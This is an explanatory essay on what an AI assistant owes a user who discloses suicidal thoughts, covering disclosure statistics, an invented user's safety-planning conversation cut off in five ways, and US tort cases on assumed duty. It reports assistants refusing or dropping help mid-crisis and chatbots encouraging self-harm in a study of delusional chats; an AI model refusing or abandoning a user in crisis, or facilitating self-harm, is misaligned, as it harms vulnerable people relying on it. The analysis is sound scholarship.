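# What an AI assistant owes a user after it starts helping in a crisis

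## What happens when an assistant starts to help in a crisis and then stops?

Companies offer general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for writing, coding and looking things up, not as a health service. People still tell them about suicidal thoughts and other emergencies, and the assistant often begins to help by asking whether the person is safe and suggesting someone to call. Sometimes it stops while the person still needs help. It may refuse to continue, reach a technical or commercial limit, or give the person a phone number and say nothing more. Lawyers, clinicians and AI developers have each worked on parts of the question of what the person can expect once help begins, but they have not settled it.

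A *crisis* is a situation in which a person may soon come to serious harm, especially through suicide or self-harm. A *disclosure* is a message in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another immediate danger.

### What a disclosure looks like

Some users say plainly that they want to die, but other disclosures are much harder to spot. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists remarks about being a burden on others or feeling cut off from them among the implicit signals. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 test conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. It sorts them into 23 types, including acute distress, suicidal thoughts, planning, the aftermath of an attempt, self-injury without suicidal intent, psychosis and eating disorders. It also records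 whether the user is contemplating harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move back and forth between these stages, sometimes within a single conversation. An assistant that stops helping partway through therefore can't assume that the user is still at the stage their first message suggested.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examined why people confide in AI, through a study of Reddit posts followed by a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems. Most often they did so because they feared burdening those they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control, rather than because human care cost too much or had a waiting list. If that holds more widely, it complicates the standard advice to "talk to someone", because a referral to a person sends many of these users back towards what they were avoiding.

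NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such person, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had confided in a "therapist" persona. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. One case can't establish that, but it shows how completely a user can hide suicidal thoughts from the people around them.

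### How common disclosures are

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) called such cases uncommon but gave no rate. In August 2026, NPR reported a figure of more than 1.35 million people a week, but it got this by multiplying the 2025 rate of 0.15% by a newer reported count of 900 million users, not from a new measurement.

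OpenAI itself warned that its 0.15% estimate might change materially. The reason is that when few users disclose suicidal plans, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million disclose such plans, and that a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would then flag 999 people wrongly and report a rate of 0.19% instead of the true 0.1%, and more than half of its flags would be false alarms. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector. The user figure also undercounts, because it includes only explicit indicators and misses people who merely hint. Even if half the flags behind NPR's total were wrong, the total would still be about 675,000 people a week on one company's product.

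Surveys of users mostly ask about distress milder than a crisis. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, though they may have told someone about the distress itself. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) described the rate at which people intend to turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts as unknown, and its own study had 58 participants.

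### What people come to count on

Stopping help does more harm if the person was relying on it, meaning that they acted, or didn't seek other help, because they counted on the helper. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults aged 18 to 49, roughly one in four AI users reported seeking human counselling less. The sample came from a commercial online panel and does not represent the country, and this kind of survey can't show that the AI caused the change. The same respondents overwhelmingly said they would still turn first to family and friends. Among the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have consulted a chatbot.

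Most users probably use the assistant alongside other help. The worry is about the minority who don't, and there is some reason to think this group overlaps with the people at greatest risk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on chatbots, and more harm from them, than other participants did.

An assistant does not always start to help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 cases in which users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of them, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These users' conversations had spiralled into delusion, so the figures are not rates for ordinary use. They suggest that a first supportive reply is common even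 in conversations that have gone badly wrong.

### One conversation, five endings

Dana, an invented user, opens an assistant on a free plan at 11:30 at night. In a long thread that she has used for work for weeks, she asks for help with an email to her manager. At turn 5 (each message from either side is one turn), she writes that the email hardly matters, since by the weekend it will be somebody else's problem. The assistant asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide. She says that she has been for weeks, that it is worse tonight, and that nobody knows.

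The assistant asks about immediate safety. Dana is alone. She doesn't expect to act in the next hour, but there are things in the flat that she would be safer without. The assistant proposes a *safety plan*, a short list that a helper and the person write together of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. By turn 28 they have listed the warning signs, two things that have helped before, and a sister, Jo. The assistant has said that they will write a text to Jo together and then make the flat safer. At turn 29 Dana writes that she is ready to write the text. The assistant should reply at turn 30, but one of five things happens instead.

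| The break at turn 30 | What Dana sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The thread reaches the context limit, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once | A notice that the chat is full, or a fluent reply that takes no account of the disclosure | The plan, and everything she would have to explain again |
| A phrase in her message triggers a refusal, a reply that declines to engage with what she said | A sentence saying that the assistant can't help with this topic | Whether she has done something wrong by telling |
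| A usage cap ends the session | A notice that her free messages return at 3 a.m. | The text to Jo, and three hours alone |
| Another model takes over | A reply in a different tone, which asks the opening questions again or goes back to the email | Whether the earlier promises still hold |
| A hotline card replaces the reply | A phone number, and no answer to what she wrote | Whether she will call, and what she would say |

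Some readers will object to the plan itself, because Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* advises making a safety plan when one feels a little steadier, and contacting a helpline or the emergency services in an acute crisis. Perhaps the assistant should have raised a helpline first. But it did start the plan, and by turn 30 Dana still lacks the half that covers the sister and the flat.

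Real products contain versions of these breaks, some of which companies introduced for safety. For example, OpenAI moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer, which is the break in the fourth row of the table. Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of company policies as of February 2026 describes Google's Gemini as redirecting high-probability self-harm prompts to crisis results without continuing the conversation. Claude's crisis banner is gentler. A detection system separate from the model displays it, and if the user dismisses it, it doesn't reappear for about two hours.

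None of the five endings contains a harmful sentence, so a test that looks only for forbidden content would pass them all. Rein and colleagues object to such tests. They argue that no one should want an assistant to refuse here, and they give an empty reply a score of zero because "silence is not a safe default for a user in crisis". Saltz and Leibowicz go further and suggest that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself be harmful. A serious counterargument is that an assistant that always stays can become a person's only confidant. What happened to Dana that evening doesn't show which view is right.

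### Continuity, referral and exit

Three things can go well or badly around turn 30, and they can do so independently.

*Continuity* means that the assistant keeps track of what the user disclosed, what they planned together and what the assistant promised, across turns, sessions and changes of model. OpenAI's "safety summaries", which it described in May 2026, are a partial example. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are meant to make the model more cautious, so that it can calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or steer towards something safer. The next model might learn from such a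 note that Dana is at risk, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the note would also include Jo's name or the unfinished step about the flat.

*Referral* means pointing the person to other help. A *cold referral* gives the user a number or a link and leaves the rest to them. In a *warm handoff*, the helper tells the next helper what they need to know and stays until they have taken over. The hotline card is a cold referral, and so is Claude's banner, because Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline. That protects privacy, which matters a good deal to people who fear what might happen if they tell someone, but Dana would have to start over with a stranger at midnight. Participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop considered the warm handoff from an AI system a largely unsolved design problem.

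*Exit* is the point at which the assistant stops helping, for whatever reason, and what it says and does there. An exit can be a good one, as when Dana says goodnight with the plan finished and Jo on her way over. *Abandonment* is a narrower term for ending help while the person still needs it, without notice or a workable replacement. By that definition, cutting Dana off at a usage cap without warning is abandonment, but it might not be if she was warned at turn 20 and the text to Jo was sent first. The hotline card is harder to classify because it depends on whether a phone number is a workable replacement when the person has just explained that nobody knows. In *withdrawal*, help ends at no clear moment, because the assistant gradually engages less and offers fewer invitations to go on talking without ever openly refusing.

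### Three senses of "owes"

"What does the assistant owe Dana?" combines three questions that can have different answers for the same night: how the model should behave, what the company legally owes her, and what anyone morally owes her.

Suppose the usage cap ends the session, and Dana puts the phone down, texts Jo without help and gets through to morning. A negligence claim needs an injury, so there is probably nothing for a court to consider. The exit was still as poor as if she had come to harm, and a standard of good conduct should rate it that way. Dana also has a moral complaint whatever the outcome, because the product encouraged her to talk, told her what would come next, and then stopped for a reason that had nothing to do with her. If the assistant instead does everything a careful clinician would ask of it and Dana still comes to harm, her family could sue even though its conduct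 may be beyond criticism.

The legal question concerns *assumed duty*, a duty of reasonable care that arises because someone chose to start helping. Families have already sued over deaths that followed long chatbot conversations. Clinicians, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, agree to a duty of care with enforceable legal limits. Their position doesn't simply carry over to an AI system, which has made no such agreement.

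On most accounts, having a duty requires the ability to grasp reasons, act on them and answer for failing to, and whether any AI system has that ability is disputed. Developers can still set a standard of conduct for an assistant without settling that dispute. Anthropic writes that when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, Claude should "react with care and compassion while pointing users towards human support". Developers can train a model to do this, and testers can check its replies against it, whatever either group believes about machine obligations. Building codes similarly set standards for fire doors, which nobody thinks have duties. A fire door ought to close by itself, and if it doesn't, an inspector can fail it and the owner has to fix it.

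The comparison also helps show who has to act. At turn 30 of the capped session the model isn't running, so no instruction to it could produce a better reply at that point. The cap is part of the product around the model. "The assistant" therefore has to mean everything Dana meets on the screen, including the filters, limits and cards as well as the model. Saying that the assistant owes her a warning before the cap means that a product that cuts her off without one falls below the standard, and the company that set the cap can change it.

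## Why would starting to help create a duty to carry on with care?

By default, American law gives a stranger no duty to help Dana. A passer-by who could help somebody in danger at no risk may walk on without being liable. The Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarises case law for judges, have contained this rule since 1934. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) traces it through all three editions. Many lawyers dislike the rule. William Prosser, a treatise writer cited in the notes to the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Farwell v. Keaton* (1976), complained that the law leaves such cases to the "voice of conscience", which in a wicked world seems to protect nobody.

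There are exceptions. People must take care over a danger they created, even innocently. Innkeepers, schools, employers and some others have duties because of their relationship with the person at risk. Someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. The Restatements' lists of special relationships don't include a software company and its users, though the latest list is open to additions. A claim on Dana's behalf would therefore most naturally begin with the fact that the assistant started helping.

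### What a claimant has to show

Lawyers call a suit for breach of an assumed duty a claim of *negligent undertaking*. The standard wording is § 323 of the Second Restatement (1965), which appears in full in the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc* (2009), a dispute over online profiles. The claim has five parts:

1. The defendant undertook to provide a service to someone, free or for payment.
2. The defendant should have recognised the service as necessary to protect that person or their property.
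3. The defendant did not take reasonable care in performing it.
4. The person came to physical harm as a result.
5. Either the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or the person came to harm because they relied on the undertaking.

The fifth part contains two grounds for liability, increased risk and reliance, which depend on different facts. Under § 42 of the Third Restatement (2012), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *In re Remick* (2019) reprints for an exam, increased risk is measured against the risk that "existed without the undertaking". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's chance of serious harm tonight is 4 in 1,000 if nobody helps, 1 in 1,000 if a careful helper finishes the job, and 3 in 1,000 if the helper drops out halfway. Dropping out is three times as dangerous as finishing, but the person is still safer than if nobody had started, so the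 helper is not liable on this ground. The helper could be liable on this ground only if the half-finished attempt raised the risk above 4 in 1,000, for instance by keeping other helpers away.

A duty based on reliance depends on what the person gave up. If a neighbour promises to drive me to hospital, I cancel my taxi, and the neighbour never turns up, they haven't added a new danger, but they have left me without the taxi I would have taken.

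Two related rules cover people who take charge of someone helpless, and services to one person that protect another.

| Situation | Second Restatement | Third Restatement | What the claimant needs besides carelessness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service that protects the person who receives it | § 323 | § 42 | Increased risk or reliance |
| Taking charge of someone who is helpless | § 324 | § 44 | Nothing more, because taking charge is enough |
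| A service to one person that protects somebody else | § 324A | § 43 | Increased risk, reliance, or proof that the helper took over a duty which the recipient owed to the third person |

The last row would matter if, for example, a university supplied an assistant to its students, because the developer's customer would be the university but the person at risk would be a student. Schwartz and Appel give the example of a community group that offers to clear the ice outside a shop but doesn't, so a passer-by slips.

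The Third Restatement is somewhat broader than the Second. A helper no longer has to recognise the service as *necessary* for someone's protection. Under § 42, it's enough that the helper knows or should know that the service will reduce the risk of physical harm. Schwartz and Appel consider this one of several changes that could greatly expand liability, and they urge courts not to adopt the broadest provisions. The duty is still limited, as before, to what the helper undertook to do. The Third Circuit found that a company that sold pumps and gave basic training in how to run them had no duty to provide comprehensive safety training, because a duty is "only as broad as" the undertaking. Knowing more about the danger than the customer did was not enough to widen the duty.

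### When a helper may stop

A helper does not have to stay indefinitely. The commentary to § 323 allows a volunteer to stop at almost any time and for almost any reason, unless the help has left the person worse off than before. Section 324 sets a similar limit on stopping for those who take charge of someone helpless.

Section 44(b) of the Third Restatement keeps the older rule that a rescuer who stops helping must not leave the person worse off than before the rescue. It adds that if the person reasonably appears to be in imminent peril of serious physical harm at that point, the rescuer must take reasonable care with regard to that peril before stopping. For example, a motorist who picks up an injured, confused hiker from a busy car park would breach the older rule by leaving the hiker on an empty forest track where nobody is passing. Driving the hiker back to the car park would satisfy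 that rule. But if the hiker is by then bleeding heavily, the newer rule also requires the motorist to take reasonable care about the bleeding before leaving, such as by calling an ambulance, even though the car journey did not make the hiker worse off.

Section 44 comes close to the duty one would want toward a person in a suicidal crisis, but it is narrow. The rescuer has to "actually take charge" of someone who appears both in danger and unable to protect themselves, and the official comments limit the duty to the danger the rescuer set out to address.

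### The rule in court

*Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (New York Supreme Court, 1935) concerned a woman who fell ill in a department store. According to the claim brought after her death, the store kept her in its infirmary for six hours without medical care. The judge assumed that the store had owed her no duty to help. But if it had left her where she was, he reasoned, some bystander "influenced more by charity than by legalistic duty" would have called an ambulance. Instead, the store took her where no bystander could see her and left her alone. He refused to dismiss the claim, and the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld his decision in *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1936) without giving reasons. There had been no trial yet, so the case establishes only that such facts would support a claim if proved.

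In *Farwell v. Keaton*, Richard Farwell, 18, and David Siegrist, 16, were out together one evening in 1966 when a group of boys chased them and beat Farwell badly. Siegrist put ice on his head and drove him around for about two hours. Towards midnight he parked at the home of Farwell's grandparents, tried and failed to wake him, and left without telling anyone. The grandparents found Farwell in the car the next morning, and he died three days later of bleeding inside the skull. A neurosurgeon testified that someone in his condition has an 85 to 88 per cent chance of surviving if a doctor sees them before they lose consciousness or within half an hour afterwards. The jury awarded $15,000. An intermediate court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court of Michigan restored it by three votes to two.

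The majority gave two reasons. Siegrist had to act reasonably once he came to Farwell's aid, and a jury could find that he hadn't. The two were also companions on a night out, and the majority thought that companions owe each other help anyway. The dissenters replied that only a doctor would have suspected so serious an injury, and that Siegrist had never taken on responsibility for Farwell's safety. Because the majority would have found a duty even if Siegrist hadn't given Farwell ice and a lift, *Farwell* doesn't clearly show how much help it takes to create one. Michigan courts still consider the case. The State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Kenworthy v. Misch* (2025) summarises an appeal ruling that considered *Farwell* and allowed a wrongful-death claim to go ahead.

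*De Long v. County of Erie*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1983, is the older case closest to a chat with an assistant, because the help consisted of a few words. Amalia De Long dialled 911 one morning in 1976 to report a burglar trying to get into her house. The call lasted about 14 seconds, and the call-taker ended it with "Okay, right away." He wrote down 219 Victoria instead of 319 and assumed that she lived in Buffalo, but she lived in the adjacent village of Kenmore, about 1,300 feet from the village's police station. The Buffalo officers found no such address, the dispatcher took the call for a fake and dropped it, and the intruder killed her.

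The jury awarded $800,000, half against the city and half against the county, and the Court of Appeals affirmed. A city is not normally liable for failing to protect a particular citizen from crime, but the 911 service had invited people to call it instead of their local police, and the call-taker had told De Long that help was coming. The court could not rule out that this assurance kept her in the house when she might have left or sought other help. It applied a principle from an earlier opinion by Benjamin Cardozo that a duty to continue arises once help has gone so far that stopping would cause injury rather than merely withhold a benefit. The Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS* makes a similar distinction in child protection. An agency's duty to investigate is owed to the public at large, but the agency can take on a duty to an individual through an affirmative act or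 agreement.

*De Long* has limits as a precedent. The court called reliance an essential element, but the defendants had not objected in time when the trial judge left it out of the jury instructions, so nobody closely examined De Long's reliance. The court also warned that emergency services work under pressure, and that a mistake with terrible consequences will not always justify damages.

In both New York cases, the helper changed what the victim or other people would otherwise have done. The store took the woman in the infirmary away from people who would have helped her, though she may not have relied on the store at all. De Long still had other ways to get help and may have given them up because of what the call-taker told her. In *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, Abraham and Kendrick (2019) treat such cases as conventional negligence. They argue, in effect, that a driver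 who fails to brake for a pedestrian has also "failed to act", and no one needs a special doctrine to explain the driver's liability. On this view, the store's wrong was the whole course of conduct, from carrying the woman off to leaving her alone, and "a duty to carry on" is a slightly misleading name for the ordinary duty not to injure people carelessly.

### Counsellors with no duty to prevent a suicide

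None of those three cases involved suicide. The Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) did, and the family lost.

Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County, died by suicide in 1979, three weeks after an earlier attempt. In hospital after that attempt, he told two of the church's pastors that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, assuming the hospital staff knew his state of mind. One of the pastors then took Nally into his home, encouraged him to keep his psychiatric appointments and arranged for a doctor to see him. Two doctors recommended a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his parents resisted. His parents later sued, arguing among other things that the pastors had negligently failed to prevent his death.

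The court held that "nontherapist counselors" (people who counsel others about emotional and spiritual problems without a psychotherapist's licence) had no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. It had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only in special relationships, such as that between a psychiatric hospital and its inpatients. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and the fact that they might have foreseen his death was not enough to create a duty. The court also called the connection between their conduct and his suicide "tenuous at best", because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks.

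This doesn't settle Dana's case, even though a general-purpose assistant has no licence and no control over her flat. The pastors kept talking to Nally and sending him to doctors, so they hadn't started helping and then stopped. His parents complained that they should have done more. The majority therefore asked whether a special relationship existed, not whether anyone had left him worse off by stopping. It also left open whether counsellors who present themselves as professionals could be liable.

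Two of the seven justices thought the pastors did have a duty. Justice Kaufman, writing for both, pointed to evidence that the church had claimed competence in "every emotional problem" without a gross physical cause, and that a manual by one of the pastors listed suicide among the problems its counsellors could handle. In his view, because the pastors had invited Nally's trust on those terms, they had to recognise the limits of their competence and advise him to seek medical care. He agreed that the parents should lose, because the pastors had met this duty and had not caused the death. His standard is undemanding, and a hotline card might well satisfy it.

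### Why beginning matters morally

Many people would think the store in *Zelenko* behaved worse by shutting the woman away than it would have by ignoring her, though few would approve of ignoring her either. Shutting her away was worse because it took away her chance of being rescued by someone else. The same reason applies to any helper who takes the place of someone else who might have helped, and it doesn't depend on promises or on what the victim believed.

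The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known account of invited trust in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that letting someone down can be wrong even without a social practice of promising. If I have led you to expect something of me, even through carelessness, and have good reason to think you will suffer a significant loss if I don't do it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. A timely warning is often enough. But if I have deliberately given you an assurance that you wanted, and we both know it, I must do the thing itself unless you release me or I have some special justification.

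A notice at turn 20 that the free session was about to end would probably meet Scanlon's weaker principle, since Dana could have texted Jo at once. It would not meet the stronger principle if the assistant then assured her that they would write the text together. However, the stronger principle is hard to apply to a model without settling whether models intend anything, because it depends on what the person giving the assurance knows and intends. The weaker one is easier to apply because it covers carelessness, and a company can be careless about the expectations its product creates.

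Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that special responsibilities arise when one party's interests depend on another's actions and choices, whether or not anyone volunteered. The more your welfare depends on what I do, the more I owe you. This explains why leaving Dana at turn 30 seems so much worse than leaving someone whose sister is in the next room. If dependence is what counts, though, a lone passer-by beside a drowning stranger has a heavy responsibility before doing anything to help, and the common law is wrong about strangers. Someone who wants to keep the common-law position and still hold the helper to account has to base the helper's duty on trust and displacement instead.

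One objection is that a duty triggered by helping will discourage help. The *Nally* majority feared that a duty to refer "may stifle all gratuitous or religious counseling". It also thought that people in need might stay silent if a disclosure could lead to involuntary commitment, and a similar fear leads some users to chatbots. The court offered no figures to support these predictions, but the duty does create an incentive to refuse. A company that wanted only to avoid claims of negligent undertaking could have its assistant refuse at turn 6, before it had given much help that could be judged negligent.

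Legislatures have partly answered the deterrence argument for volunteers. By the time of *Nally*, California had exempted several kinds of rescuer from ordinary negligence liability, including untrained people who give CPR. It is doubtful that commercial assistants deserve the same protection. The *Nally* court was defending "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", and a company that can plan its usage caps months ahead is in a very different position from a passer-by who has seconds to decide. The duty requires only reasonable care from such a company, which might mean a warning before the cap or a few extra messages. That seems unlikely to deter it from helping at all. The deterrence argument has much more force against a duty to prevent every suicide.

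### Dana at turn 30

Suppose the usage cap ends Dana's session without warning and she suffers serious physical harm before morning. Any lawsuit would be against the company, since nobody can sue the model.

Parts of § 42 fit this case well. A safety plan exists to reduce the risk of physical harm, and a company that has trained its assistant to respond to suicidal thoughts would have trouble denying that it knew this. The company also sets the cap and can tell when a session is about to reach it. A jury could find it careless to let the session run out without notice after the list of warning signs but before the text to Jo.

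Whether the assistant's words amount to a service is less clear. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that alcohol was not allowed at his party but did nothing to enforce the rule. The court found no undertaking because they had merely voiced an intention. Other decisions are more generous to claimants. *Bjerke v. Johnson*, a Minnesota case, notes that a review of the case law found no decision requiring an explicit promise. In *Beury v. Hicks*, a woman told a tree-trimming crew that she was worried about a tree, and was told not to worry and that it would be checked the following summer. The trial judge let the jury decide the case on reliance. English law covers advice through a related idea, "assumption of responsibility". Nolan (2019), in *Assumption of Responsibility*, cites a ruling that an architect owed a duty of care to friends she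 had helped for free.

The better reading is that Dana received a service. In *Bell*, the words described something the parents would do later, and they never did it. A safety plan made in conversation consists of words, so by turn 28 the assistant has performed half of it. The company's stronger reply would be that it undertook only to provide a writing tool, and perhaps said in its terms that the tool was no substitute for care. But the assistant asked Dana about suicide and proposed the plan, and those acts are better evidence of what it took on than terms she may never have read.

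Section 44, which requires imminent peril, fits Dana's case badly. She is awake, at home and holding a phone. The assistant can't move her, lock anything away or keep anyone else from reaching her, so it is hard to say it has taken charge of her. She also told it that she didn't expect to act within the hour, so whether the peril is "imminent" is open to argument. To apply the section, a court would have to treat someone in a suicidal crisis as unable to protect herself, and sustained guidance as a form of control. Neither step is absurd, but the section was written with physical rescues in mind.

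The hardest question is what Dana would otherwise have done. If she would have rung Jo at 11:45 and didn't because the assistant was there, she has a claim similar to De Long's. If she would have told nobody, the assistant didn't take the place of other help, and the company can say that half a plan was better than none. The claim is therefore weaker the more isolated the user is, which is awkward because isolated users may need the help most. Surveys of how people seek help can't show what any one person would have done.

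Even an isolated user could show a narrower kind of reliance. The assistant set the order of the plan, with the text to Jo first and making the flat safer second. Dana may have put off the second step because the assistant had told her they would come to it next. If so, she relied on its guidance in leaving a protective step undone, and the chat log would contain the evidence. Few claimants in the older cases had a written record of what the helper told them and when.

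Even then, her family would have to prove that the break caused the harm. In *Farwell*, a surgeon could give the odds of survival with prompt treatment. No expert could give comparable odds for one more hour with an assistant, and Dana had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks before she mentioned them. The company could also argue that suicide is a person's own act, so its carelessness didn't legally cause her death. The *Nally* court discussed an earlier California case, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), that rejected this kind of defence, but only where the defendant had acted intentionally. For negligence, the best answer comes from the hospital cases that the *Nally* court distinguished. A psychiatric ward takes precautions because a patient may attempt suicide, so the patient's suicide can't excuse the ward's failure to take them. The same reasoning could apply to a safety plan if a court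 first accepted that the company had taken on the job of helping Dana stay safe.

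## Have courts applied assumed duty to chatbots?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 could block a claim on Dana's behalf before any judge considered what the assistant had taken on. The law protects online services from liability for what other people post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo*, the Ninth Circuit held that it barred a claim of negligent undertaking.

### A broken promise at Yahoo

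In late 2004, Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted profiles of her on Yahoo without her consent. The profiles contained nude photographs and her work contact details, and men she didn't know began to phone her and turn up at her office. She wrote to Yahoo four times over the next few months. Nobody answered until the day before a local news programme was due to cover the story, when Yahoo's director of communications rang her. The director said she would personally take Barnes's statements to the team that dealt with unauthorised profiles, and that they would take care of it. By her own account, Barnes relied on this and did nothing more. She sued after hearing nothing for about two months.

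As in *De Long*, someone gave an assurance, and the person in trouble relied on it and took no further action. But the judges asked what exactly Yahoo had undertaken to do, because the word "undertaking" is "meaningless without the following verb". Yahoo had undertaken to *remove* the boyfriend's material, and deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. Holding Yahoo liable for doing it badly would treat it as the publisher of that material, which section 230 forbids.

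Barnes's other claim survived. Contract law sometimes enforces a promise that nobody paid for if the person who made it could foresee that the other would rely on it, and the other did rely on it and changed position substantially as a result. The court reasoned that this duty comes from the promise, not from publishing. But the promise must be as clear as a contractual offer, and "an attempt to help a particular person" is not enough. A company can also easily avoid the duty by disclaiming any intention to be bound. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether Barnes could meet these conditions.

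### Text that the model writes itself

Section 230 stops courts from treating a company as the publisher or speaker of information only if the information came from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Yahoo had written none of the profiles. But when an assistant proposes a safety plan to Dana, no other user wrote the plan, and the company that built the model is at least partly responsible for it.

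The company could reply that the model learned from other people's text and that Dana's own messages prompted the answer. The Ninth Circuit accepts that a company can offer "neutral tools" without becoming the creator of what users make with them. That rule might protect an assistant that repeats a web page, but the defense is much harder to make for advice that a model composed for one person. Dana's side could also say that their complaint is about help the assistant began and didn't finish, not about any text, since stopping halfway through a safety plan isn't a publishing decision in any ordinary sense.

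Another part of the statute may be more useful to the company. It protects providers, including those that helped write the material, when they act in good faith to restrict access to material they consider objectionable. A company whose filter refuses to discuss suicide could argue that the refusal is such a restriction. A plaintiff could respond that the filter withheld the assistant's own next reply, and that nobody considers the second half of a safety plan objectionable. The company can't make the same argument about a usage cap, because it set the cap for pricing reasons and not to restrict access to objectionable material.

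For a chatbot, the outcomes of Barnes's two claims would probably be reversed. Section 230 should not bar the undertaking claim, while the promise claim would face an obstacle in the terms of service, where the company can state that nothing its model writes binds it.

### A duty that came from releasing the product

The fullest ruling on duty so far, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, rests on a basis other than assumed duty. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her son Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on Character.AI, an app that Character Technologies built, allegedly with help from Google, which is also a defendant. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, but the judge said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's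 output was speech "at this stage".

The judge considered one form of assumed duty but didn't rely on it. Under Florida law, nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a duty to prevent it, but one can assume that duty by taking custody and control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had never had physical custody of her son. She pointed instead to the company's control over its app, but the judge observed that she had cited no authority for treating that as equivalent to custody. The judge found a duty under a different Florida rule, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions against it. On Garcia's allegations, releasing the app had created such a risk.

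A duty of that kind begins on the day of release, and the company owes it equally to users who never mention suicide. It concerns whether the app was dangerous, not whether anybody started helping and then stopped. The custody route is closer to § 324, which covers taking charge of someone helpless and fits a chat badly for the reasons that apply to Dana. According to the judge's summary of the arguments, neither side raised § 323.

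Her treatment of product liability may be more useful to someone in Dana's position. She accepted that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is reasonable for a character's remarks on suicide, but a usage cap that gives no warning is an easier case, since a lawyer could describe the whole defect without quoting any replies.

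Goldman expected the defendants to contest duty again at summary judgment, when a judge looks at evidence instead of allegations. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before reaching that stage, and the court dismissed the case with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Beatrice Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the agreement covered several such suits. The case therefore leaves one trial judge's view, under Florida law, of allegations she had to assume were true.

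### The opposite complaint in Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, 16, who died by suicide in April 2025. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc. First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims, none of them for negligent undertaking. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both product liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and losses Adam suffered before he died.

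The Raines object that ChatGPT kept talking when it should have stopped, which is nearly the reverse of Dana's complaint. They allege that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when OpenAI launched it in 2022. In May 2024, five days before releasing a model called GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The parents say Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April.

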